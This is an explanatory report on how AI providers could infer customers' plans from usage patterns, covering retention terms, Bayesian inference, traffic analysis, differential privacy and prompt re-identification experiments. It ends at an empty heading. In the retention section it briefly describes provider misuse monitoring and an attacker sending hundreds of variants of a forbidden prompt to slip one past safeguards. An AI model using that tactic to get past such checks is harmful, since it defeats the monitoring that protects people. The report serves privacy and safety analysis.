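# What AI providers can infer about their customers' intentions from usage patterns

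## What an AI provider can see of a customer's use

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI model and answers requests from customers, who may be people or organisations and may send their requests directly or through a reseller. Most customers use models that run on computers they do not control, so they have to hand over their questions to get answers. Over weeks, these questions form a usage pattern made up of regularities in topic, volume, timing and sequence, and in how the customer reacts to the answers. A provider could use that pattern to estimate things the customer never told it, including the customer's plans. Providers already do a version of this when they look for signs of misuse. It is less clear how well it would work for inferring a company's expansion plans, a ministry's policy or a rival laboratory's research.

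A furniture retailer's staff might ask a model to translate employment contracts into Polish, summarise Polish payroll tax and compare warehouse rents near Poznań. Together, these requests suggest that the retailer may be planning to open in Poland, even if nobody says so. The route the requests take and the terms of the contract determine how much of this the provider receives and how long it keeps it.

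### The path of a request

The request starts in the user's trusted local environment, which *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) defines as the user's device plus any other infrastructure the user trusts, such as an employer's servers. The paper counts everything sent with the typed prompt as part of the query, including documents, images and code. Attachments often reveal more than the prompt. For example, an employee may type only "translate this" above a contract that names the job, the salary, the town and the starting date.

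Software that calls a model can send the provider more than the user's latest message. In the basic form of Anthropic's programming interface, which other programs use to call the model, each request includes the full conversation so far. An agent, a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools, also sends back the contents of files and the results of commands. A single request late in a task can therefore contain hours of earlier work.

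Encryption protects the request from outsiders while it crosses the internet, but someone has to decrypt it at the other end. OpenAI has the network company Cloudflare do this for requests to its US and European addresses, inside the region the customer chose. The provider's machines then handle readable text, unless special hardware or cryptography prevents it.

The provider can also record request metadata, which is everything that accompanies a prompt other than its text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), which covers its consumer services, lists the internet address, date and time, device, time zone, features used and actions taken, along with the user's name, payment details and transaction history. OpenAI also receives information from outside sources, such as marketing vendors that know about potential business customers.

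For the programming interface, OpenAI has a separate category called system data, which includes account information, metadata, usage statistics, billing, support requests and the "structured output schema", a template in which the customer prescribes the fields of an answer. A provider could infer much about the retailer's project from fields named "warehouse_site", "lease_start" and "local_headcount", without reading any prompts. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company caches such templates separately from prompts for up to 24 hours after their last use, and it tells health-care customers to keep patient information out of the field names.

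Providers can also see the output of safety classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of misuse. OpenAI may store this output in its abuse-monitoring logs with the prompts and answers.

A provider can also see some of the customer's reactions to an answer. A thumbs-down is an explicit rating. Implicit feedback is a reaction that shows what the customer thought of an answer without rating it, such as a retry, an edit, an acceptance or a rejection. How much implicit feedback the provider gets depends on whose software the customer is using. The provider can log clicks in its own app or coding tool. Through the programming interface, a retry appears as a second, similar request, and an edit made later in a word processor does not appear at all. The provider always has billing data because it charges by usage, and a daily count of usage per model is enough to show growth, a product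 launch or a slow month.

### How the view changes with the access route

A consumer app gives the provider the fullest view of one person. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company keeps chats until the user deletes them, then schedules them for removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. OpenAI may train its models on chats unless the user opts out. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it and keeps that data for five years, according to its *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2025).

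Consumer terms also matter to organisations, whose employees may use personal accounts for work. Alistair Paterson, who runs Harmonic Security, told The Stack, a technology news site, that even organisations with enterprise licences show "a huge amount of inadvertent personal account use". Paterson's firm sells protection against this, so "huge" may be an overstatement, but such use is plausible. If the retailer's property manager pastes the lease into a private account, the company's contract with the provider does not cover that use.

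With a business account, the provider sees named employees under one organisation, so it can tell which people work on which topics. It usually doesn't train its models on what they submit. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* states that the company excludes business content from training by default. Individuals are harder to tell apart when a company uses the programming interface, because the provider sees the company's access key. The requests often come through the company's own product, which mixes evidence of the company's plans with its customers' questions.

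When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud company, that company may handle the data instead of the model's maker. Anthropic remains the data processor (the party that handles the data on the customer's behalf) on its own interface, in Microsoft Foundry and in one of two versions on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock and in the other Google version, the cloud company is the data processor. This division is less clear for the strongest models. Google tells customers that to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on its platform, they must enable sharing of prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, whereas Anthropic states that the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's automated tools work on logs that Google stores. A customer who chose a cloud company to keep its requests from the model's maker would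 need to read both sets of terms.

A provider can see less when a customer uses its model through a contractor. If a ministry buys a service from a firm that calls the model on its behalf, the provider sees the firm's account, and the ministry appears only in the text of prompts and outputs, if at all. The firm can give the provider information about its customers. Anthropic, for example, offers "user profiles" in which a business can store metadata about its end customers, and Anthropic keeps these profiles until the business deletes them.

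A developer sees the least when customers run its model on their own network, because the prompts never leave that network. If the surrounding software sends no usage reports back, the developer may learn only that someone obtained a copy of the model. Ganesh and colleagues examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting prompts and found that close to half relied on running a model locally. This works only for models whose developers let customers have a copy, and the customer has to supply the hardware.

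### How long the record lasts

A provider can detect a pattern only across the records it still keeps. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have similar default retention terms for business use of their APIs. *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists Anthropic's retention periods. Google Cloud stores less text from most of its own models but keeps flagged text for longer than a month.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
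|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days, in abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | No routine logging for most Google models; up to 30 days for models designated "frontier" or "advanced" |
| Material flagged as possible misuse | Longer than 30 days if the law or protection from harm requires it | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 years | Up to 90 days for most Google models |
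| Training of models | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Not from abuse-monitoring logs |

The type of contract matters as much as the provider. Google lets authorised employees read flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms, but by default exempts larger customers with a negotiated master agreement. For developers who use its separate Gemini interface, Google stores prompts, context and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic's seven-year retention period means that a score can be kept for five years after the text needed to check it is gone.

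### What zero data retention leaves visible

Zero data retention is a contractual promise not to store prompts and answers after processing. Providers grant it to approved organisations on request. It restricts storage, but the provider's machines still have to read every prompt to answer it.

Providers that promise zero data retention still keep quite a lot. OpenAI's terms don't count account records, usage statistics and billing as customer content, so OpenAI still has a record if a customer suddenly sends ten times its normal traffic to the strongest model. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if they flag a session, it may hold the text itself for up to two years. Its promise also excludes usage statistics from its coding tool, Claude Code, when the customer has metrics logging switched on. Features that need storage aren't covered either. An uploaded file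 stays until it expires or the customer deletes it, and a batch of queued requests stays for 29 days. On Google's platform, a customer who lets the model consult Google Search cannot stop Google from storing the resulting queries for up to three days, though Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes them as not associated with any customer.

From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data storage for its most capable models on every platform, even for customers who had zero data retention. The company argued in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In its example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. The series reveals the attacker's intention, even though each variation may look harmless or merely odd.

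OpenAI agreed with the diagnosis but drew a different conclusion. In August, it wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that "potentially harmful intentions become clear only when multiple interactions are viewed together". It proposed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as opposites, but in September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* described a similar arrangement. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic that the customer can store in its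 own cloud account, and alerts go straight to the customer.

These designs change who receives the result of the inference, but the inference still takes place on readable text, across sessions. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for particular models, with written notice, when this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it.

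Two leading providers have said that sequences of requests reveal intentions that single requests do not. This is decent evidence for the general idea, but both companies were justifying a product decision, and neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Misuse is also relatively easy to detect because the provider knows in advance roughly what an attack looks like, whereas it has no such pattern to look for when a furniture retailer is about to enter Poland.

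### From identity to intention

A provider might try to infer who the customer is, what kind of customer it is, what it is doing now, or what it intends to do next. For the retailer, these would be its name, its trade and size, its research into Polish rents, and its decision to open a warehouse. This report is about intention, which is the hardest of the four to verify.

A provider can check a guess about a customer's identity against payment records, and a guess about its size or trade against public sources. The customer's current activity is largely visible in the text it sends. But the provider has no similar record for checking a guess about intention. A retailer that asks about opening a warehouse may be undecided, or its staff may be answering a consultant's questionnaire. Later events do not settle the question either, since a retailer that never opens the warehouse may still have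 planned to until the bank refused the loan.

Automated analysis makes this worse because it always produces an answer. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns outside researchers that the company's model, when required to judge every conversation, will do so without grounds. In its invented example, the model infers that a user dislikes running because the user asked for book recommendations.

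The same document lists privacy harms that outsiders might cause with Anthropic's published usage research. They include linking a named person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about them, and exposing an organisation's non-public activity, such as a company's unannounced product plans. Anthropic evidently thinks that usage data can contain such plans. But the list is not evidence that Anthropic looks for them, because it does not cover the company's own handling of customer data, and the published studies excluded business and API traffic.

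To reason about what a provider could do, privacy researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious provider, which delivers the service correctly but tries to learn all it can from what it sees. They use this assumption to work out how much a customer has exposed, not to accuse any provider. Ganesh and colleagues point out that protecting against such a provider takes different mechanisms from protecting against a malicious attacker.

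Providers are known to use this data for narrower purposes. They search for misuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to estimate users' ages and personalises advertising for people on its free and cheapest plans. It states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users, but in US state privacy laws "sensitive" generally means matters like health or religion, so the statement would not cover a business plan. The policy also does not apply to content from the programming interface. Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but a company could keep that commitment and still have an analyst study which customers' usage was growing.

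The US Federal Trade Commission has warned that model companies could infer sensitive business data from their customers' use, but none of these terms shows that a provider reads customers' commercial or political plans for its own advantage. The terms restrict the use of text most tightly. Google, for instance, limits its abuse-monitoring logs to monitoring abuse. OpenAI describes its use of system data much more loosely, as "to manage and operate the services", and zero data retention does not remove that data.

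## The theory of inferring intention from many weak signals

A question about takeover rules is a weak signal that a customer is planning a takeover. Firms planning one are somewhat more likely to ask than other firms, but customers ask for many other reasons. Probability theory has a simple, exact rule for combining such signals. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the numbers that go into it.

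### Combining signals with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1:99 mean one chance in favour for every 99 against, or a probability of 1%. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of CIA-sponsored research, writes the rule as R = P × L. P is the odds before the new evidence and R is the odds after it. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the chance if it is false. If an analyst thinks troops are twice as likely to move to a border when war is imminent as when it isn't, L is 2, and a report of such a movement doubles the odds of war.

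Suppose that 1% of firms like the furniture retailer are preparing to take over a competitor, so the odds start at 1:99. The provider then sees three signals, whose ratios are invented for this example. An employee asks when the buyer of shares in a listed company must disclose its stake (ratio 5). Someone asks for a comparison of a competitor's last five annual reports (ratio 4). The finance team's evening usage rises sharply (ratio 3).

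1:99 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60:99, or about 38%

The strongest signal alone would have raised the probability only from 1% to about 5%.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once we assume the hypothesis is true, or assume it is false, seeing one signal doesn't make another more or less likely. Signals often fail this condition. Perhaps one analyst sent both the disclosure question and the annual reports while writing a single briefing on the competitor. Firms with no takeover plans write such briefings too, so even at those firms the annual reports are fairly likely to accompany the disclosure question. If the ratio for the annual reports is therefore only 1.5, the odds come to 22.5:99, or about 19%, which is half the estimate we got by assuming independence.

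Usage data is full of repetition, so many of its signals are not independent. An agent that retries a failing task forty times produces forty requests but roughly one piece of evidence. If an analyst gave each retry a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and multiplied them all, the odds would rise by a factor of almost 1,500.

The analysts in the CIA research judged only the likelihood ratios, and a machine updated the odds, partly because some psychologists had found that people were better at judging single items than at combining all the evidence. Zlotnick claimed only that the results justified further testing, and described several problems that a provider would also face. Evidence becomes outdated because governments, like companies, reconsider their decisions. Some evidence also influences the plan it is supposed to reveal. President Kennedy's 1962 warnings to Moscow against putting missiles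 in Cuba might have suggested that missiles were coming, but Kennedy hoped the warnings would prevent it. Similarly, if a model tells the retailer that regulators would probably block the purchase, the conversation is evidence of interest in a takeover, but it also gives the retailer a reason to drop the idea.

Completed takeovers become public, so a provider could estimate its likelihood ratios by comparing the accounts of known buyers in the months before their announcements with the accounts of other firms. But OpenAI and Anthropic delete most business prompts within 30 days, which would often leave only billing and usage statistics to compare. The provider would also count firms that quietly abandoned a takeover plan as firms that never had one.

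### Rare intentions and false alarms

When a provider screens all its customers for a rare intention, most of its flags can be wrong even if its detector catches most cases. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 business customers are preparing a takeover, and the detector catches 90% of those 100 but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That makes 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of flags are right. Someone who assumes a flag is probably right because the detector catches 90% of cases commits the base-rate fallacy. They overlook the base rate, which is how common the intention is before anyone looks at the evidence. In odds form, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds that a customer is preparing a takeover from 1:99 to 18:99.

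*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) presents a harsher case from computer security. A small network produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions leave traces in about 20 of them. Even if a detector caught every trace and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond at that rate.

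The false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate here. If the takeover detector caught all 100 firms instead of 90, the share of correct flags would rise only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for security teams, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. For the takeover detector, a second flag would raise the probability to about 77% if it were independent of the first. It probably wouldn't be, because law firms, business schools and financial newspapers would set off the same detector week after week.

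Whether a 15% hit rate is useful depends on what the provider wants to do. It would be a terrible basis for closing accounts, because the provider would punish 495 innocent customers along with the 90 it flagged correctly. But for a provider seeking a commercial advantage, 15% is fifteen times better than picking customers at random, and it narrows 10,000 candidates to 585 for an analyst to examine. The base-rate problem therefore protects a customer with a real secret less than it might seem to.

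### The mosaic theory

Intelligence lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that harmless items can reveal a secret when combined. Brookings' *Mosaic Theory, Conditional Probability, and the Totality of the Evidence* (2016) quotes the legal scholar David Pozen's 2005 definition, in which the completed mosaic "is worth more than the sum of its parts".

US courts took up the idea in secrecy cases of the 1970s. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court wrote that an item that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone with a broad view of the scene. Judge Robb quoted that passage in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978) and compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". The plaintiffs in *Halkin*, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War, wanted to know whether the National Security Agency had acquired their international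 messages. Robb held that even a yes or no was a state secret, because foreign governments that knew whose messages the agency had acquired could work out which circuits it monitored and what US intelligence was concerned about. The reasoning transfers easily to AI, because a provider has all the questions a ministry asks its model, and those questions also show what the ministry is concerned about.

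The main criticism is that the theory can justify almost any secrecy. An agency can say that any document might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and a judge who has not seen the others can't show otherwise. The *Marchetti* court itself called judges "ill-equipped" to review such claims. Jaffer's *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) accepts the theory as a fact about the world but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Pozen considers the theory especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, and the secrecy researcher Charles Davis made a similar complaint to Defense Media Network in 2011.

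Warnings about AI providers are open to the same criticism. The claim that a provider could deduce a company's strategy from its daily usage totals is testable only when someone specifies the strategy, the signals, and roughly how much more common those signals are among companies with that strategy than among others.

Judges have also disagreed about how to weigh a mosaic of evidence. In the Guantánamo detention cases, Judge Gladys Kessler objected that a mosaic is only as persuasive as its tiles and the glue between them. She found that Mohammed Al-Adahi's ties to Osama bin Laden, his stay at an al-Qaida guesthouse and his time at a training camp each fell short of proving that he belonged to al-Qaida. The appeals court reversed her decision in *Al-Adahi v. Obama*, where Randolph (2010) wrote that she had failed to appreciate conditional probability because she dismissed each item before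 considering the next.

Randolph was right about the arithmetic, since ratios of 5, 4 and 3 would also look inadequate one at a time. But Kessler's point about the tiles still holds. A report that is equally likely to appear whether or not the allegation is true has a ratio of 1 and adds nothing, however many other reports surround it. The evidence also overlapped. By Randolph's own account, the guesthouse was a staging post for recruits on their way to the camp, so a stay there made attendance at the camp likely. The two facts together therefore deserve less weight than the product of their separate ratios.

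### Traffic analysis

Traffic analysis means learning from who communicates, when and how much, without reading the messages. It has military origins. *Introducing Traffic Analysis* (Danezis and Clayton, 2007) recounts that a British ship cut Germany's transatlantic cables in August 1914, which forced German messages onto radio, where anyone could listen. In 1941, British analysts reconstructed the German air force's radio network and confirmed that a unit had nine aircraft rather than twelve, which improved their estimate of the air force's total strength.

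Danezis and Clayton also quote Michael Herman, a former British intelligence official, who wrote that a target's communication patterns give "indications of his intentions and states of mind". Herman compared this to a neurologist studying the brain waves of a silent patient. Most of the historical successes established only the size, location or structure of a force, which is better evidence of what it could do than of what its commanders had decided.

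Renesys, a company that monitored the internet's public routing announcements, inferred something closer to customers' plans. It sold intelligence on when large customers of internet service providers were starting to move to a competitor, and it needed no access to anyone's messages.

Traffic analysis is useful to an AI provider even though the provider can usually read the text. Traffic data is cheaper to process than content, and Danezis and Clayton note that intelligence services often use it to choose targets for more expensive surveillance. Much of it also remains available under zero data retention. Suppose a company's legal department opens thirty accounts in a week, sends very long prompts every night and stops on a Friday. That suggests a deadline, perhaps for an acquisition, though a lawsuit or an audit would produce much the same pattern. Patterns across accounts have also helped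 providers identify distillation campaigns, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy puts a ceiling on the likelihood ratio itself. The customer's software adds random noise to a request before sending it. Let M be the noising procedure, x and x′ any two requests the customer might have made, and y what the provider receives. The procedure is ε-differentially private (ε is the Greek letter epsilon) if, for every choice of x, x′ and y,

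Pr(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) = y)

where e is about 2.718. This is the "local" form that Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, use for prompts, because the provider is the party the user doesn't trust. The original form, which Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, restate, compares two databases that differ in one person's record.

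Dividing both sides by the probability on the right gives a likelihood ratio of at most e^ε, and swapping x and x′ gives a minimum of 1/e^ε. One noised request can therefore change an observer's odds by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. The same limit applies to odds about the customer's plan, provided the plan affects what the provider sees only through the request. With ε = 1, one request can raise a 1% probability that the customer is planning a takeover to at most about 2.7%.

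*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a stricter setting with a staff survey. A manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee answered "no" to a question about feeling supported. If the published counts satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0.1, they can move that estimate only to between 48% and 52%, even if the manager knows everyone else's answers.

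The limit weakens as requests accumulate. If each request has its own noise and its own ε, the epsilons add up and the permitted factors multiply. Ten requests at ε = 1 allow a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which is enough to raise a 1% suspicion above 99%. This is the most the provider could learn, and ten routine requests would reveal far less.

A finer calculation, called advanced composition, helps when each epsilon is small. With Kazan and colleagues' formula, a hundred requests at ε = 0.1 have a combined epsilon of about 6.3 instead of 10, so the permitted factor is about 550. In exchange, the inequality has an added tolerance of one in a million. For ten requests at ε = 1, the formula gives a higher combined epsilon than simple addition.

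Prompts use up this privacy budget quickly. Batan Arachchige and colleagues randomise each character separately, choosing from 94 possible characters, so the epsilons add up even within one word. To keep each character unchanged half the time, their procedure needs an epsilon of about 4.5 per character, or 41 for the word "warehouse", and at that level the formal limit gives almost no protection. In practice, the method relies on language models being bad at guessing rare strings such as names and phone numbers. The models are good at restoring common words, so a prompt's subject is much harder to hide than the identities of the people it mentions.

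Apple's early use of differential privacy shows why a low privacy loss per item can be misleading. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found an epsilon of only 1 or 2 for each item a computer sent to Apple. But the system allowed a total epsilon of up to 16 across four applications, and renewed that allowance every day.

The accumulation can be stopped for a fixed fact. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that send medical measurements to an untrusted service. When the agent added fresh noise each time, an attacker who asked for the same values 16 times instead of once cut the average reconstruction error from 21.8% to 6.2%. The paper's remedy, RootGuard, adds noise once and reuses the stored result for every later answer, so repeated questions reveal nothing more.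 This suits a business plan much less well than a blood glucose level, because each stage of the plan produces requests about new facts.

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from general knowledge. In an example from Kasiviswanathan and Smith, a study finds that smoking causes lung disease, and an insurer raises Alice's premium because she smokes. The insurer would do this whether or not she took part in the study. Similarly, a provider might learn from other customers that furniture retailers are buying each other. It would then assign higher odds to an acquisition involving this retailer before looking at any of its requests.

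### Why intention is harder to infer than activity

If someone asks a model how attackers exploit a known flaw in a web server, the provider can see what they asked but not why. The person may be a researcher, a defender patching the server, a student or an attacker. All four could type the same question, and a likelihood ratio can't distinguish between people who behave identically.

Zlotnick described the same problem in military warning. A large country threatens a small neighbour and moves troops to the border. The analyst has already seen the threats and military alerts, and the only serious alternative to invasion is heavy pressure that stops just short of it. Troops would move in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the report of troop movements barely changes the estimated chance of invasion. If an invasion follows, the movements look like strong evidence in hindsight.

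The takeover example has a similar flaw. Firms that fear being taken over also study disclosure rules, read a competitor's accounts and work late. Suppose that 1% of firms are preparing a takeover, another 1% are preparing to resist one, and both groups are 60 times as likely as the remaining 98% to produce the three signals. The odds among the three groups become 60:60:98, and the probability of a planned takeover is about 28%. More evidence of the same kind would make it clearer that the retailer is thinking about a takeover, but could not raise the probability that it is the buyer above 50%. To go higher, the provider needs a signal that distinguishes buyers from targets, such as a request for a loan to pay for the shares.

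Courts and enforcement teams sometimes don't need to infer intention. Randolph saw no need to establish why Al-Adahi had gone to the training camp, because voluntarily joining al-Qaida was enough to justify detention. A provider can likewise forbid an act whatever the motive, but this doesn't help when it wants to know a customer's motive or plan.

*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter from a CIA book on the psychology of analysis, warns that constructing a detailed scenario makes the event seem more probable to the analyst. This is a particular risk if a provider asks a model to explain what a customer is trying to do, since models easily write plausible scenarios.

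A customer may mislead the provider on purpose. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan moved its aircraft carriers' radio operators ashore so that American listeners would think the fleet was still in port. In 1991, British forces replayed radio traffic from an earlier exercise to mislead Iraq about where they were attacking, as Danezis and Clayton recount. A company could send decoy requests about competitors it has no interest in buying. If many companies did so, such requests would become weaker evidence about honest customers too.

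Suspecting deception doesn't solve the problem, because analysts judge whether a report is genuine partly by what they already believe. Zlotnick gives the example of Cuban refugees who reported in 1962 that they had seen what looked like missiles near Havana. Analysts who thought Moscow would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe.

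## Experiments on what prompt text gives away

A provider can combine weak signals only if it knows they come from the same customer, as it does when they come from a named account. Some customers try to prevent this by using an anonymising proxy, which removes the sender's identity before forwarding prompts, but the provider can still read the text. Researchers have tested whether the text is enough to link prompts to the same customer, and how well models can guess an author's age, job or location from it. They have run far fewer experiments on inferring what a person is planning, and hardly any on inferring what an organisation is planning.

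### Linking anonymous prompts to known users

In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied re-identification, or linking an anonymous prompt or conversation to a known author. They assumed an honest-but-curious provider and a trustworthy proxy that hides account names, network addresses and timing. The provider has the text of the anonymous prompts and older conversations that some of the same people held under their own accounts.

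The researchers used two public collections of real conversations. WildChat supplied 172,509 conversations that 25,357 users had with OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025. SWE-Chat supplied 3,989 sessions from 2026, in which 146 users worked with coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code. The researchers kept only what the users wrote. They treated the newest quarter of each collection as anonymous and the older three quarters as the provider's records, as if every user had switched to a proxy on the same day.

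The researchers mostly used text embeddings to match old conversations with new ones. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so two questions about Polish payroll tax would get similar lists even if they shared few words. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 turned each conversation into 3,072 numbers. The simplest attack finds the older conversation whose numbers are closest to those of the anonymous one and guesses that the same person wrote both. The researchers also tried comparing each anonymous conversation with the average of a user's older ones, and training a classifier to tell users apart.

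The test was "open-set", meaning that the true author might not be in the provider's records. The attack therefore needs a threshold for how close a match must be to count. If the threshold is too loose, the attack will attribute strangers' conversations to known users. At a 10% false acceptance rate, this happens at least once for 10% of the strangers. At that rate, the embedding attacks correctly matched at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known SWE-Chat users when the records were recent, and for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5% and 1%, respectively.

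The SWE-Chat result is based on only about 30 known users, so 50–75% is roughly 15 to 22 people. If an attack identified 18 of 30, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 42% to 75%. The WildChat result is much more reliable because it is based on 500 to 1,500 known users, depending on which records the attacker had.

A provider acting on these matches would also face the base-rate problem. Suppose 1,000 people use a proxy and the provider has records on 100 of them. At the WildChat rates, it would correctly match about 10 of those 100, but it would also attach wrong names to conversations from about 90 of the 900 people it has no records on. If it had records on 900 of the 1,000, it would correctly match about 90 and misattribute conversations from about 10 of the other 100. Both calculations ignore cases where the attack mistakes one known user for another. A proxy therefore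 protects its users better when many of them have never had an account with the provider.

Old records worked less well than recent ones. Adding more records did not reliably help, because it also added more people who could be mistaken for the true author.

A provider can also group anonymous conversations by author without learning who each author is. Pham and colleagues measured this with a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when each group contains only one author's conversations and includes all of them. Their methods scored about 0.45–0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4–0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1–0.3 for naive baselines. Grouping could be almost as useful as identification for inferring plans. If a provider can tell that the same unknown customer asked about takeover disclosure rules and a competitor's annual reports, it can combine the two signals, and the customer may reveal its name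 in a later prompt.

### Why coding sessions were easier to link

The average SWE-Chat user had 27 conversations, compared with 7 for WildChat, and the conversations had twice as many turns. This gave the attack more text to work with and more chances to succeed, since one correct match was enough. There were also far fewer possible users to match against. The gap between 50–75% and 10% is therefore partly due to the datasets, and doesn't mean that programmers have unusually recognisable writing.

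Developers' projects are probably recognisable from their prompts. A developer may work on the same program for weeks and mention the same features and bugs in each session. The researchers removed file paths, web links, usernames and the names of repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code), but descriptions of what the program does would remain. Some sessions had no username, so the researchers treated the repository as the "user", and a correct match for those sessions meant recognising a project. This is a risk for a company that wants to keep an unannounced product secret.

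### Rewriting the prompts

The rewriting tools that Pham and colleagues tested made little difference to the share of users the researchers could re-identify. One tool, StyleRemix, made every prompt more formal. Another, from the anonymous-access service OpenAnonymity, replaced names of people, companies, projects and places with placeholders, and removed emoji, catchphrases and odd capitalisation.

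These tools have to preserve the request so that the customer gets a useful answer, but the request is mostly what an embedding represents. If the furniture retailer asks for warehouse rents near "a Polish city" instead of Poznań, its question still resembles last month's question about Polish warehouses. The tools also have to prevent every correct match, because the researchers counted a user as re-identified after just one.

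The researchers' own defence, PromptEmbAD, left the prompts unchanged and added a message designed to make the embedding model treat the conversation as if it were about something else, such as beekeeping. This interfered with grouping more than the other tools did but didn't meaningfully reduce re-identification. A provider could also look for the added message and delete it.

They also tried replacing words at random under differential privacy, with an epsilon of 100 per word, which is far too high for the formal guarantee to protect anyone. The attack still re-identified about 40–50% of the known SWE-Chat users, and a model judging the rewritten conversations rated 53% of them unusable.

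### Inferring personal attributes

Staab and colleagues began this line of research in 2023, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). They found that language models could infer attributes such as age, location and occupation from indirect clues in text, and that anonymising the text first gave only limited protection. Later work extended the attack to images, where more capable models generally made better guesses.

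*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) formally defines the usual test. The researcher has texts by many users and knows the true value of each user's attributes, such as age. A model guesses these attributes from the texts, and the researcher counts the correct guesses. This works for age because everyone has one, but a company's intentions are harder to record as attributes with known values.

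Some attacks don't need the user's text. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on a customer's own machines and search the web. An internet service provider can see which sites such an agent visits and when, even though encryption hides the pages. One question sends the agent to between 70 and 140 sites, which leaves a distinctive trail. The researchers trained a model on trails from known prompts, then used it to reconstruct new prompts from their trails. By their own measure of similarity, it recovered over 73% of what the prompts asked for and the subject knowledge in them. It also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits from several sessions. Running a model locally keeps prompts from the AI provider, but the agent's browsing can still expose them to an internet service provider.

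Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, also recovered the condensed descriptions that personalised agents keep of their users. They did this by observing how the agents handled ordinary requests, which an outsider could make. Their attack, UMPeek, looks at choices the request left to the agent. If someone asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent suggests only vegetarian places, the user may be vegetarian. UMPeek repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs, then tries a different task, such as ordering catering. It accepts a claim about the user only if later behaviour supports it and nothing contradicts it.

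UMPeek scored 0.619 with at most 16 follow-up requests, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong claims and missed ones. The best earlier attack scored 0.100. Li and colleagues then tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented user histories and 20 targets per service. UMPeek averaged 0.500 on these services, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative.

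The attacker in this experiment is someone who deals with the agent, such as a supplier. A provider that hosts the agent often doesn't need the attack, because it can read the profile whenever the agent puts it into a prompt. Much of UMPeek's success also came from choosing the next question well, which an honest-but-curious provider can't do because it sees only what its customers happen to ask. In a separate comparison with about 15 follow-ups each, UMPeek scored 0.651 when it adapted its questions and 0.281 when it used a fixed list.

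### Reconstructing a goal from a series of requests

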